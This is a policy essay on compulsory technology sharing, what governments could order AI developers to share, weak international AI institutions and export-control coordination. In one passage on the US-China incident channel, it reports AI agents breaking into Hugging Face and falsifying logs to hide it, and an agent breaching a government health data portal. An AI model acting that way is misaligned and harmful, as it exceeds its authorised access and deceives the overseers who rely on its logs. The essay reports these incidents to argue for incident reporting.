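Bell patents received 0.02 more citations per patent per year. Each would otherwise have received an estimated 0.115 a year, so follow-on invention rose by roughly 17%. The two groups had received nearly the same number of citations from 1949 to 1954, which supports the comparison. Citations are a noisy measure of follow-on invention because patent examiners add some of them.

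Most of the gain came from newcomers. Citations by individual inventors and small, young companies rose 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. Large gains appeared in measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. The researchers found none in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about, and their 2020 published version reaches the same conclusion.

Anyone could now use Bell's patents to build telephones, but few could sell them, because Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. An AI start-up could face a similar problem if it received a leading developer's technology but couldn't rent enough computing power to run it, or could reach customers only through a cloud company that sold a competing model.

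Bell shared more about the transistor than the settlement later required. In April 1952, while the lawsuit was still pending, it explained the technology to more than 100 people from 40 companies at a nine-day symposium, which included a tour of its transistor factory. Thirty companies then took licences, each paying $25,000 in advance.

Citations to the transistor patents rose by an estimated 52% from 1953, but they did not jump again when the licences became free in 1956. The estimate is uncertain because few inventions are comparable to the transistor. The timing suggests that standard terms open to everyone mattered more than the price, and the teaching probably helped too. An order to share an AI training method would likely also need to require the developer's engineers to explain how they use it.

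The settlement doesn't seem to have made AT&T cut its research spending, which stayed at about 0.5% of operating revenue from 1949 to 1960. That is weak evidence about AI companies. AT&T was a monopoly whose regulators set its rate of return, so it had little to gain by spending less. It could also charge reasonable royalties on any patent issued after the settlement. An AI company that has to persuade investors to pay for its next model could cut research much more, especially if it expected the government to make it share that model too.

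### Sharing as the price of entering a market

A government can also require foreign companies to share technology as a condition of doing business in its country. A company can refuse by staying out, but that is realistic only if it can afford to lose the market.

China used technology-sharing requirements to build its car industry. Early joint ventures between foreign and Chinese carmakers mostly assembled imported kits, which taught the Chinese partners little. A 1994 policy banned the kits, required research centres and local parts, and limited the foreign partner to 50% of the venture. China lifted the ownership limit in 2022.

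In March 2018 the United States complained to the World Trade Organization that China's written rules on patents and technology contracts treated foreign companies' intellectual property unfairly (New, 2018, *US Files WTO Case Against China For Violations Of Global Patent Rules*). The Trump administration also made a broader accusation, that companies had to give up their intellectual property to enter China's market (Bacchus, Lester and Zhu, 2018). This is harder to prove because officials can apply pressure in private, and a company waiting for a permit has good reason not to report it.

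China's Foreign Investment Law, passed in March 2019, partly addressed the charge that China forces foreign firms to transfer technology. It requires technical cooperation to be voluntary and bars officials from using administrative means to force a transfer. Pressure is still hard to prove, since an official can delay a permit without mentioning technology.

The trade complaint never led to a ruling. The panel hearing it suspended its work at the United States' request, with China's agreement, according to a WTO notice from June 2019. By then the United States had put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, partly over forced technology transfer. The US trade representative's office (USTR) says its measures led to the "Phase One" trade agreement the two countries signed in 2020.

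Researchers have since tried to measure how much Chinese companies learned. In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) looked at whether Chinese carmakers picked up their foreign partners' particular strengths. BMW's joint venture, for example, made cars with strong engines. If Brilliance, BMW's Chinese partner, learned from BMW, the cars it made on its own should have had better engines than other Chinese brands' cars, even if they were no better in other respects.

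Chinese partners picked up these strengths, but the effect was modest. When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on an aspect of quality, its Chinese partner's own models scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on the same aspect, according to a 2024 draft of the study. Learning through the partnerships accounted for 8.3% of the improvement in the partners' own cars between 2001 and 2014, relative to Chinese carmakers without a foreign partner. This excludes anything the whole industry learned from having foreign companies in the country, so the total benefit to China was probably larger.

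The know-how spread mainly through workers who changed jobs and through shared suppliers, and very few patents changed hands. Jiang, Keller and colleagues found in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* that joint ventures also helped Chinese companies outside the partnerships in the same industry, and that this benefit grew after China eased its requirements when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Foreign companies may bring better technology when they have more control over it, which would make strict requirements partly self-defeating.

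A country that wants AI know-how could require a developer to open a research centre with a local partner and train engineers there. The country would need a market big enough for the developer to accept those terms, which rules out most poor countries. In the car industry, this kind of learning took years, and many AI methods would be out of date after that long. The developer's own government might also forbid the arrangement. American export rules can cover teaching a controlled method abroad, and China similarly restricts outgoing technology.

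### Vaccines in return for virus samples

Countries that can't bargain alone can try to bargain through a treaty or similar agreement. In 2011, World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted a framework for flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Countries send virus samples to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. Before receiving any, a vaccine maker signs a contract with WHO that commits it to at least two benefits from a list. The options include donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserving at least 10% at affordable prices, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

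The contract is useful because the company makes its promise while it still needs the sample. But no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver the vaccine if the countries where they make it wanted to keep it.

WHO's members tried to extend the idea to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted on May 20, 2025 and which WHO describes as legally binding. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, quotes its main promise, which is that once a pandemic emergency began, manufacturers that had joined the system would aim to give WHO quick access to 20% of their production of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. They would donate at least 10% of their production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices.

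Countries can't sign the agreement until they finish an annex setting out how the exchange would work. They missed a deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. A ninth round of talks ended on November 13 without a final text, although WHO reported significant progress, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March 2027. Countries aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly that May, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

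Members disagree mostly about when users of the system should have to commit to sharing benefits. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that more than 80 countries, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable benefits from the start. The European Union and other industrialised countries objected that strict terms at the earliest stage of research could slow it, burden small companies and lead users to bypass the system.

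Developed countries also want to let people use genetic sequences anonymously. That would make it nearly impossible to trace who owes what, and developing countries could hand over data with no guarantee of vaccines (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). The scope was also unsettled in October, and the open questions included whether to exclude flu viruses (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

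Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks negotiators are relying on the wrong leverage. A company can often get the same pathogen or its sequence from someone else, so a country that withholds its own copy may gain little. He would instead enforce sharing when governments approve the finished product for sale, since a manufacturer can't avoid that step.

His argument applies well to AI. A poor country might offer a developer health records or recordings of a local language in exchange for access to a model, but once a copy of the data is online, other developers can use it without a deal. The country could more easily enforce a condition on selling AI services to its citizens. But its threat to block sales would be credible only if its citizens could do without the product, and a small country would probably lose more from a boycott than the developer would.

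### What a government could order an AI company to share

Sharing a model's weights is the most drastic option. The recipient gets the whole model and can adapt it to local needs if it has enough computing power to run it. But the recipient can also remove the safeguards, and if it lets the weights leak, the owner loses an asset that may have cost billions of dollars to build.

Giving others access to a model is much safer than giving them its weights, because the developer can block people who misuse it. Access may be all a hospital or small company needs. The developer pays for the computing, may lose some sales, and has to watch for distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs of the first. The main drawback for recipients is that they still depend on the developer and its government.

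Computing time is more like vaccine doses than a patent. A government can reserve a fixed share of a data centre, count the hours and stop when the order expires. The recipient can train or run any models it chooses, but the owner can't use or sell those hours. The owner also knows less about what the recipient is doing than it would if the recipient were using the owner's model, so a large grant of time would need some checks on what people train with it.

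Forced sharing is easiest to justify for safety methods. These include tests for dangerous abilities and ways of blocking harmful requests, such as the classifier that Anthropic trained after the June export order. Sharing them makes other companies' models less dangerous and does little harm to the owner's business, unless customers choose its models for their safety. However, detailed information on how to get past a safeguard should go only to people who can fix the problem.

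| What the company shares | Cost to the owner | Benefit to the recipient | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high and permanent | High, if it has the computing power to run them | High, because nobody can recall them |
| Access | Computing costs and some lost sales | High for ordinary users, but they stay dependent | Moderate, because the owner can watch and cut off users |
| Computing time | Rises with every hour shared | High for groups with skilled staff | Depends on what they train or run |
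| Safety methods | Usually low | Moderate, and mostly for other developers | Low, apart from details of how safeguards fail |

The timing of an order also affects how much compensation a developer needs to recover its costs. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and expects to earn $125 million a month from it, after running costs, for the year before rivals catch up. Without an order, it would earn $1.5 billion. If the government ordered it to give competitors the weights after four months and its sales then stopped, it would have earned only $500 million and would need another $500 million in licence fees to break even. If the order came after eight months, the developer would already have recovered its costs.

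Delaying an order to share weights protects the developer's investment but makes the order less useful. By most 2026 measurements, the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so after eight months a competitor might be able to download something nearly as good for free. Such an order is therefore likely to be either very costly to the developer or of little use to anyone else. A model with an ability that open developers had failed to match might be an exception.

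### Sharing with poorer countries

One argument for making firms share AI with poorer countries is that companies have little commercial reason to serve people who can't pay much. A model that helps a nurse diagnose patients may be most useful where there are few doctors, and letting one more clinic use it costs far less than training it did. Poorer countries also face cyberattacks from criminals using open models. If only defenders in rich countries can use the strongest closed models to find software flaws before criminals do, hospitals and banks elsewhere will stay exposed for longer.

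Critics worry that sharing spreads dangerous abilities. This is a strong objection to handing over an advanced model's weights, which a government could use to monitor its own citizens or attack its neighbours. The objection is weak when applied to subsidised access to a model the developer already sells around the world, since someone with bad intentions could buy a subscription. For a model like Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, officials could extend access to a few trusted defenders in each country.

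A treaty could require countries that receive AI technology to make a commitment in return, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does by offering peaceful nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. A developer that provides only access to its AI could enforce such a condition by cutting off a recipient that broke it.

The other main objection is that compulsory sharing discourages investment. This objection is strongest when the recipients are competitors or large customers. Cheap access for poor countries loses the developer few sales, as long as nobody resells it in rich ones. Rich governments could also buy the access and donate it, so that taxpayers bear the cost rather than the developer. They would have to fund this every year, which may be why treaties tend to put the obligation on manufacturers instead.

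Access to a model may not help much on its own where electricity and internet connections are unreliable or few people know how to adapt it to local work. Evidence from Chinese carmakers suggests that trained workers spread more knowledge than patents do, so the same money could be better spent training local engineers.

A recipient country would also need to know that its access would last. The June order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers regardless of their contracts, and it could also have cut off a clinic using donated access. A developer's promise of continued access is therefore worth little unless its government makes the same promise.

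## What voluntary international AI institutions can and cannot do

A government can promise another country lasting access to a model, or promise to withhold an advance if its rival does the same, and later break that promise. An international body could in principle enforce such promises, but none of the bodies that deal with AI can do so against a powerful state. They depend on their members' consent, and most require very little of them.

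### What members have to do

The AI summits require the least of their participants. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to keep assessing their models' risks, set thresholds for acceptable risk and be more open, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. The promises were voluntary, so a company that broke one would mainly risk its reputation. Governments are also free to refuse commitments, and the United States and Britain faced no penalty when they declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025.

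National AI safety institutes formed a network in November 2024 to compare their methods of testing models. No institute can require another to test a model or share its results. The British and American institutes chose to test Kimi K3 together in 2026. If the unpublished American framework for reviewing models stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments, the network cannot override it.

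The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments discuss it. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). They published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reports that their first full report is due in 2027. The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and gives every government an equal seat. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that neither body can produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

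Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that many governments care more about getting AI than about holding it back, though the ranking doesn't show what the US or Chinese government wanted.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has written a treaty on AI. The 2024 convention imposes legal duties on states that ratify it, according to GPPi, a German policy institute. But it doesn't cover national defence, and it allows exceptions for national security. It also leaves out most research on systems not yet available for general use, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, and Computer Weekly adds that each state decides how to cover private companies. An unreleased model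 in a company's laboratory could therefore fall outside the convention for several reasons. Magliveras found in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will be structured more like a permanent institution. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil and Venezuela, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The number of signatories later rose to 38, but the first group included no major Western democracy (The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026)). In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

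WAICO's members will pay annual dues based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The organisation can also take money from companies and individuals if its governing Council approves. The Council must try to reach consensus, but if it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 18 countries could pass a decision at a meeting of 26. A country that disliked the result could leave with a year's notice, though it would still owe any unpaid dues.

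The agreement covers only civilian AI. Its aims include wider access to AI and joint work on open-source software, so it is much better suited to sharing advances than to withholding them.

WAICO needs three ratifications to begin work. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives November 26 as the date the agreement takes effect. That may be the date of the Russian decree, in which case the treaty would still need a third country to ratify it.

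The United States and China agreed separately in September 2026 to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes AI. Neither statement, as quoted there, commits either country to withhold anything. Two days before their presidents met in Shenzhen in November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

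| Body | What a member must do | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Nothing beyond what it chooses to promise | None |
| Network of safety institutes | Nothing, though members can test models together | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nothing | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Follow the treaty's rules after ratifying it | None while no state has ratified it |
| WAICO | Pay dues once the agreement is in force | No reported penalty for ignoring the Council |
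| US-China dialogue | Talk, and warn the other side of serious incidents | None announced |

### How the promises compare with conduct

Researchers have done little to test whether any of this changes what companies and governments do. The UN panel counted more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of guidelines worldwide and found that hardly anyone tests whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

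Governments' actions since making their promises give some indication of whether they will keep them. In two years, countries that signed the Council of Europe's convention had not ratified it, so it did not bind them. China is promoting an open-source ecosystem through WAICO, while its ministries propose to add much of the AI industry's technology to the country's export-control list. The two policies don't strictly conflict, because a country can share older models and keep its newest methods at home. But WAICO members probably won't get China's newest technology.

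American and Chinese officials have kept talking during a trade dispute. The Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips days before the two countries' leaders met on November 19, and China threatened countermeasures. At the meeting, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

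Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed on human control of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement both as requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as covering only major operations. The first version would apply to a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. An outsider would also struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or just clicked to approve it. The pledge could still influence military planners in both countries, but neither government could easily prove that the other had broken it.

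### Why consent runs out

Even a government that wants restraint has a reason to break its promise. Suppose states A and B have each found a dangerous AI advance, and each decides whether to withhold or exploit it. The table gives the payoffs, with state A's first.

| | B withholds | B exploits |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A exploits | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, to a race, worth 2. But if B withholds, A gets 4 by exploiting the advance and 3 by withholding. If B exploits it, A gets 2 by exploiting it too and 1 by withholding. A therefore does better by exploiting the advance whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If they choose only once, both end up with 2, even if they promised each other beforehand to withhold.

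Restraint becomes possible if they face the same choice again and again. Let δ be how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It is lower if a government is impatient or doubts that the agreement will last. Suppose that each state withholds until the other cheats and then never withholds again. A state that keeps its promise gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

and a state that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round:

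4 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ).

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when δ is 1/2 or more, meaning that a payoff in the next round counts for at least half as much as the same payoff now.

This assumes that the other state notices right away. If it takes n rounds to notice, the cheat collects 4 in each of them, and the condition becomes

δⁿ ≥ 1/2.

If each round is a month, the bar rises quickly.

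| Months before the other state notices | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Therefore, when a secret training run could stay hidden for a year, a deal between two governments will hold only if both are very patient. A leader who expects to leave office soon, or who thinks a successor will abandon the deal, may not be patient enough.

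A bigger prize also raises the bar. If a lone cheat gets T instead of 4, and the other state notices after one round, restraint requires

δ ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 2).

At T = 10, next month's payoff must count for at least seven-eighths as much as this month's. If a government believes that one breakthrough would put it permanently ahead, the threat of retaliation may not deter it at all, since its rival would have no later round in which to punish it. Whether AI could give a government such a lead is disputed, but the belief alone could have this effect.

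The model leaves out a great deal, including every other country. Leaving out those countries matters less for leading AI models, because the United States has an estimated 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to figures cited by the UN panel and reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

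A more serious problem is that the threat of retaliation works only if a state has something left to take away. The United States already keeps its best chips from China. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the best that Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that they had ordered few. Threatening to cut off the H200 would therefore do little to keep China to an AI agreement. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for restraint, but American officials defend them as a way to stay ahead and would be reluctant to give them up.

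### What voluntary bodies can build

Supporters of voluntary bodies can accept all of this and still argue that binding rules need groundwork. Two governments can't enforce a ban on dangerous models until they agree on how to measure danger, and officials who already know each other will reach that agreement more easily. In the game above, shared tests make it clearer what counts as cheating, and regular contact may help each side notice it sooner.

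Some of that groundwork is under way. Bessent said he expected the American and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Governments without strong AI institutes can use the UN panel's assessment, which neither Washington nor Beijing wrote. Voluntary promises can also become law. California's legal duty to publish a safety framework, for example, goes further than the openness that 16 companies promised in Seoul.

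Countries will find it harder to agree on shared tests if they split into two camps. The Rio Times warns that an audit or certificate accepted by one bloc may not count in the other. WAICO could widen that split, especially if its Council adopts standards while every major Western democracy stays outside the organization.

The US-China incident channel is probably the most useful of the voluntary arrangements, because both countries gain from a warning even if they barely trust each other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, Beijing might take it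 for a deliberate attack unless Washington quickly explained.

But the American government can only pass on what it knows. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones justify an alert. Congress has not required companies to report such incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, so a hospital could be offline for two weeks before a report is due. A voluntary channel between the two governments would therefore work much better if each compelled its own companies to report.

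Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still sees the talks as a way to build confidence. That seems right for the next year or two, though confidence will affect how an advance spreads only if it leads the two countries to accept some limit on what they do.

### Treaties that tried to compel

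The most ambitious attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The Security Council would punish violators, and no permanent member could veto its own punishment.

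The dispute was largely about who would go first. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The commission endorsed the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

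The Baruch Plan would have allowed a majority of the Security Council to force a great power to comply, but enforcement would have required a war, or at least a believable threat of one, and only the United States had the bomb. Soviet leaders therefore had reason to see the plan as control by their rival. An AI treaty could run into the same dispute over who goes first. China would be reluctant to freeze its position while American companies were ahead, and the United States would not want to give up its lead before it could inspect Chinese data centres.

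The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, avoided the quarrel by letting five great powers keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the other members' nuclear material, and have traditionally aimed to detect any diversion of bomb-ready material within about a month. That corresponds to the lowest bar in the table for the game above. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its commitments, it reports the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

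The nuclear non-proliferation system cannot be used to force a great power to comply, because the five countries that may keep nuclear weapons can also veto Security Council sanctions. Its record against smaller states is mixed. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, partly because they mostly checked sites that Iraq had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons through years of sanctions. A member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, which is faster than it could leave WAICO.

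Most countries have nevertheless stayed in the treaty and never built a bomb. Inspections were not the only reason, since some countries never wanted a bomb and others relied on an ally's protection. The inspectors also had the advantage of looking for uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and can be measured.

### Proposals for a binding AI agreement

AI chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material that an AI treaty could track. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model, and inspectors would track chips to verify the limit. The agreement would also ban research that brings such AI closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

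The ban on research makes sense because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. If a treaty left research free and capped training runs at a tenth of the computing a dangerous model needs today, the cap might stop working within a year or two. The treaty would have to keep lowering the cap until it interfered with ordinary uses of AI.

Research is also much harder to inspect than a data centre, which uses a lot of electricity and is difficult to hide. A few people with modest equipment can work out a better training method in secret. Interviews and whistleblower protections might expose some of these projects, but inspectors would probably take far longer to notice one than to notice a missing shipment of chips. Even under a treaty, an American ban on publishing research would have to survive a First Amendment challenge, because American courts put the Constitution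 above treaties.

Other campaigners want narrower rules. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours to forbid. Governments could accept a short list of bans more easily than a halt to research, because they would give up less. But a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, would not stop either country from developing a stronger model.

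Neither kind of treaty could force the United States or China to comply if it left enforcement to the Security Council, where both have a veto. Under MIRI's proposal, each country's compliance would depend mainly on pressure from the other, backed by the rest of the coalition. This is the same repeated game, with inspectors added to detect cheating sooner. They could detect a large training run much sooner, but would help much less with a discovery that can be written down in a notebook.

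## Getting other countries to apply the same controls

Allies who want to keep an advance from the same rival don't need the rival's consent, which is the hardest part of an AI treaty to get. But they do need each other's cooperation, because one country's export ban does little if the customer can buy the same thing from a company elsewhere, and the country with the ban loses the sale.

When the United States restricted what its makers of chip factory equipment could sell to China, foreign competitors used the restrictions to win Chinese customers, according to a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2024). Losing a sale can do lasting damage because the money helps pay for a competitor's next machine. The report advises Washington to limit further controls of this kind and consider rewarding allies who join in.

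Governments have tried to close gaps between countries' controls by forming a group whose members can veto each other's sales, by reaching an agreement among the few countries that make an essential machine, and by applying their own law to goods made abroad.

### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In 1949 the United States and its West European allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It operated without a treaty and grew to 17 members, including Japan. The members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc generally had to ask the others, and any one of them could block the sale.

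The veto made restraint easier to accept, because a French company that gave up a sale knew that a West German company couldn't make it instead. But it also let the United States hold up its allies' trade, which they resented. The allies had joined partly under pressure, as a 1951 American law threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

CoCom had no enforcement body, so each member government enforced the lists under its own law. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler model that the rules allowed, so no other member had a chance to veto the sale.

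American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, which are harder to track. How much they helped is disputed. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived, and Norwegian investigators found that companies in other CoCom countries had sold advanced machine tools too.

A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and gave two employees suspended sentences. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 the US Congress stopped the American government from buying from Toshiba and Kongsberg for three years and banned imports from the subsidiaries directly involved. Japan also raised its penalties for illegal exports. The American measures threatened far more money than the Japanese fine did. Much of CoCom's force therefore came from the American market rather than from its own rules.

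### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, covers weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It has 42 members, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and Russia is one of them.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists, but each government decides for itself which exports to allow. If the Netherlands refuses to license a machine, another member can still sell a similar one. The lists are still useful because exporters in dozens of countries work from the same technical descriptions. But they are a poor basis for keeping something from a particular country, especially if that country is a member or a close partner of a member.

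### The deal on chipmaking machines

To control chipmaking machines, the United States needed only two partners, the Netherlands and Japan. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. American and Japanese companies make many of the other machines that advanced factories need.

Japan's export licence rules took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch rules followed in September and covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. These are a generation behind ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light and which the company has never shipped to China.

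The alignment also changed the American rules. In October 2023 the Commerce Department added more equipment to its own controls, apparently to match what Japan and the Netherlands had just restricted, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. A later American update offered exemptions and incentives to countries with matching controls, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Japan and the Netherlands thus gained some freedom from American licensing and still made the decisions about their own companies.

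Countries that adopted the controls faced a backlash from China. It protested against the Dutch rules, and in July 2023, days after the Netherlands published them, it announced licence requirements for exporting gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

ASML's Chinese sales held up for a while because its customers could still buy older machines. China accounted for 29.1% of the company's sales in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The controls are one possible reason for the expected fall, and stockpiling is another. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory-chip makers had stockpiled enough deep ultraviolet machines for three years of expansion, which would reduce new orders even without the controls.

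### The American threat to act alone

American lawmakers consider the allies' rules too loose. The MATCH Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would give the administration 150 days to negotiate comparable controls, with a possible 90-day extension. If talks failed and further delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign equipment.

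The bill also covers repairs, software updates and other services for machines that Chinese factories already own. This may be its strongest provision. More than 300 ASML machines operate in China, and IO+ reports that without the company's maintenance, factories would turn out fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months. Customers can't fully protect themselves from that by stockpiling. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, says a full ban on servicing could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%, or €4.6–4.9 billion on 2025 figures.

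The Dutch government calls the bill's reach into other countries unacceptable and prefers to judge licences case by case. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on November 25 that his government was working to block it. The lead sponsor's office expected Congress to include the bill in the annual defence act, Zhang reports. Until the bill passes, the Netherlands and Japan decide which of their companies' machines need a licence.

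Dassen argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and China is trying to build its own machines anyway. But losing ASML's maintenance would give Chinese factories a stronger reason to buy Chinese ones.

The Dutch have a stronger complaint about inconsistency. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences for certain chips bound for China would be refused with case-by-case review. It is hard to ask an ally to give up billions in sales while an American company regains some of its own. Under CoCom, the Netherlands could have vetoed the American sales.

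### Applying American law to goods made abroad

The Commerce Department would enforce the MATCH Act through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. A chip made in Taiwan with American design software and American machines may contain no American parts, so the usual test of American content would not cover it. The rule can still require an American licence, depending on what the chip is and who will receive it.

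Nearly all advanced chips have such a connection to the United States. A foreign factory that ignored the rule would risk losing the software, machines and spare parts it needs to operate. This gives the US government leverage over companies that American courts cannot easily reach.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has expanded the rule several times. In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added more chips and chip equipment. In May 2025, the bureau also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A data centre that switched to these Chinese chips to avoid American rules could therefore still break them.

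### The data-centre rule of November 2026

Until 2026, the chip controls had a large gap. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links these rentals to a sudden rise in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, though some of those chips were probably then smuggled into China. In a case Mondaq describes, a Chinese company's engineers reportedly carried 80 terabytes of data to Malaysia, trained AI models there and planned to bring the models home.

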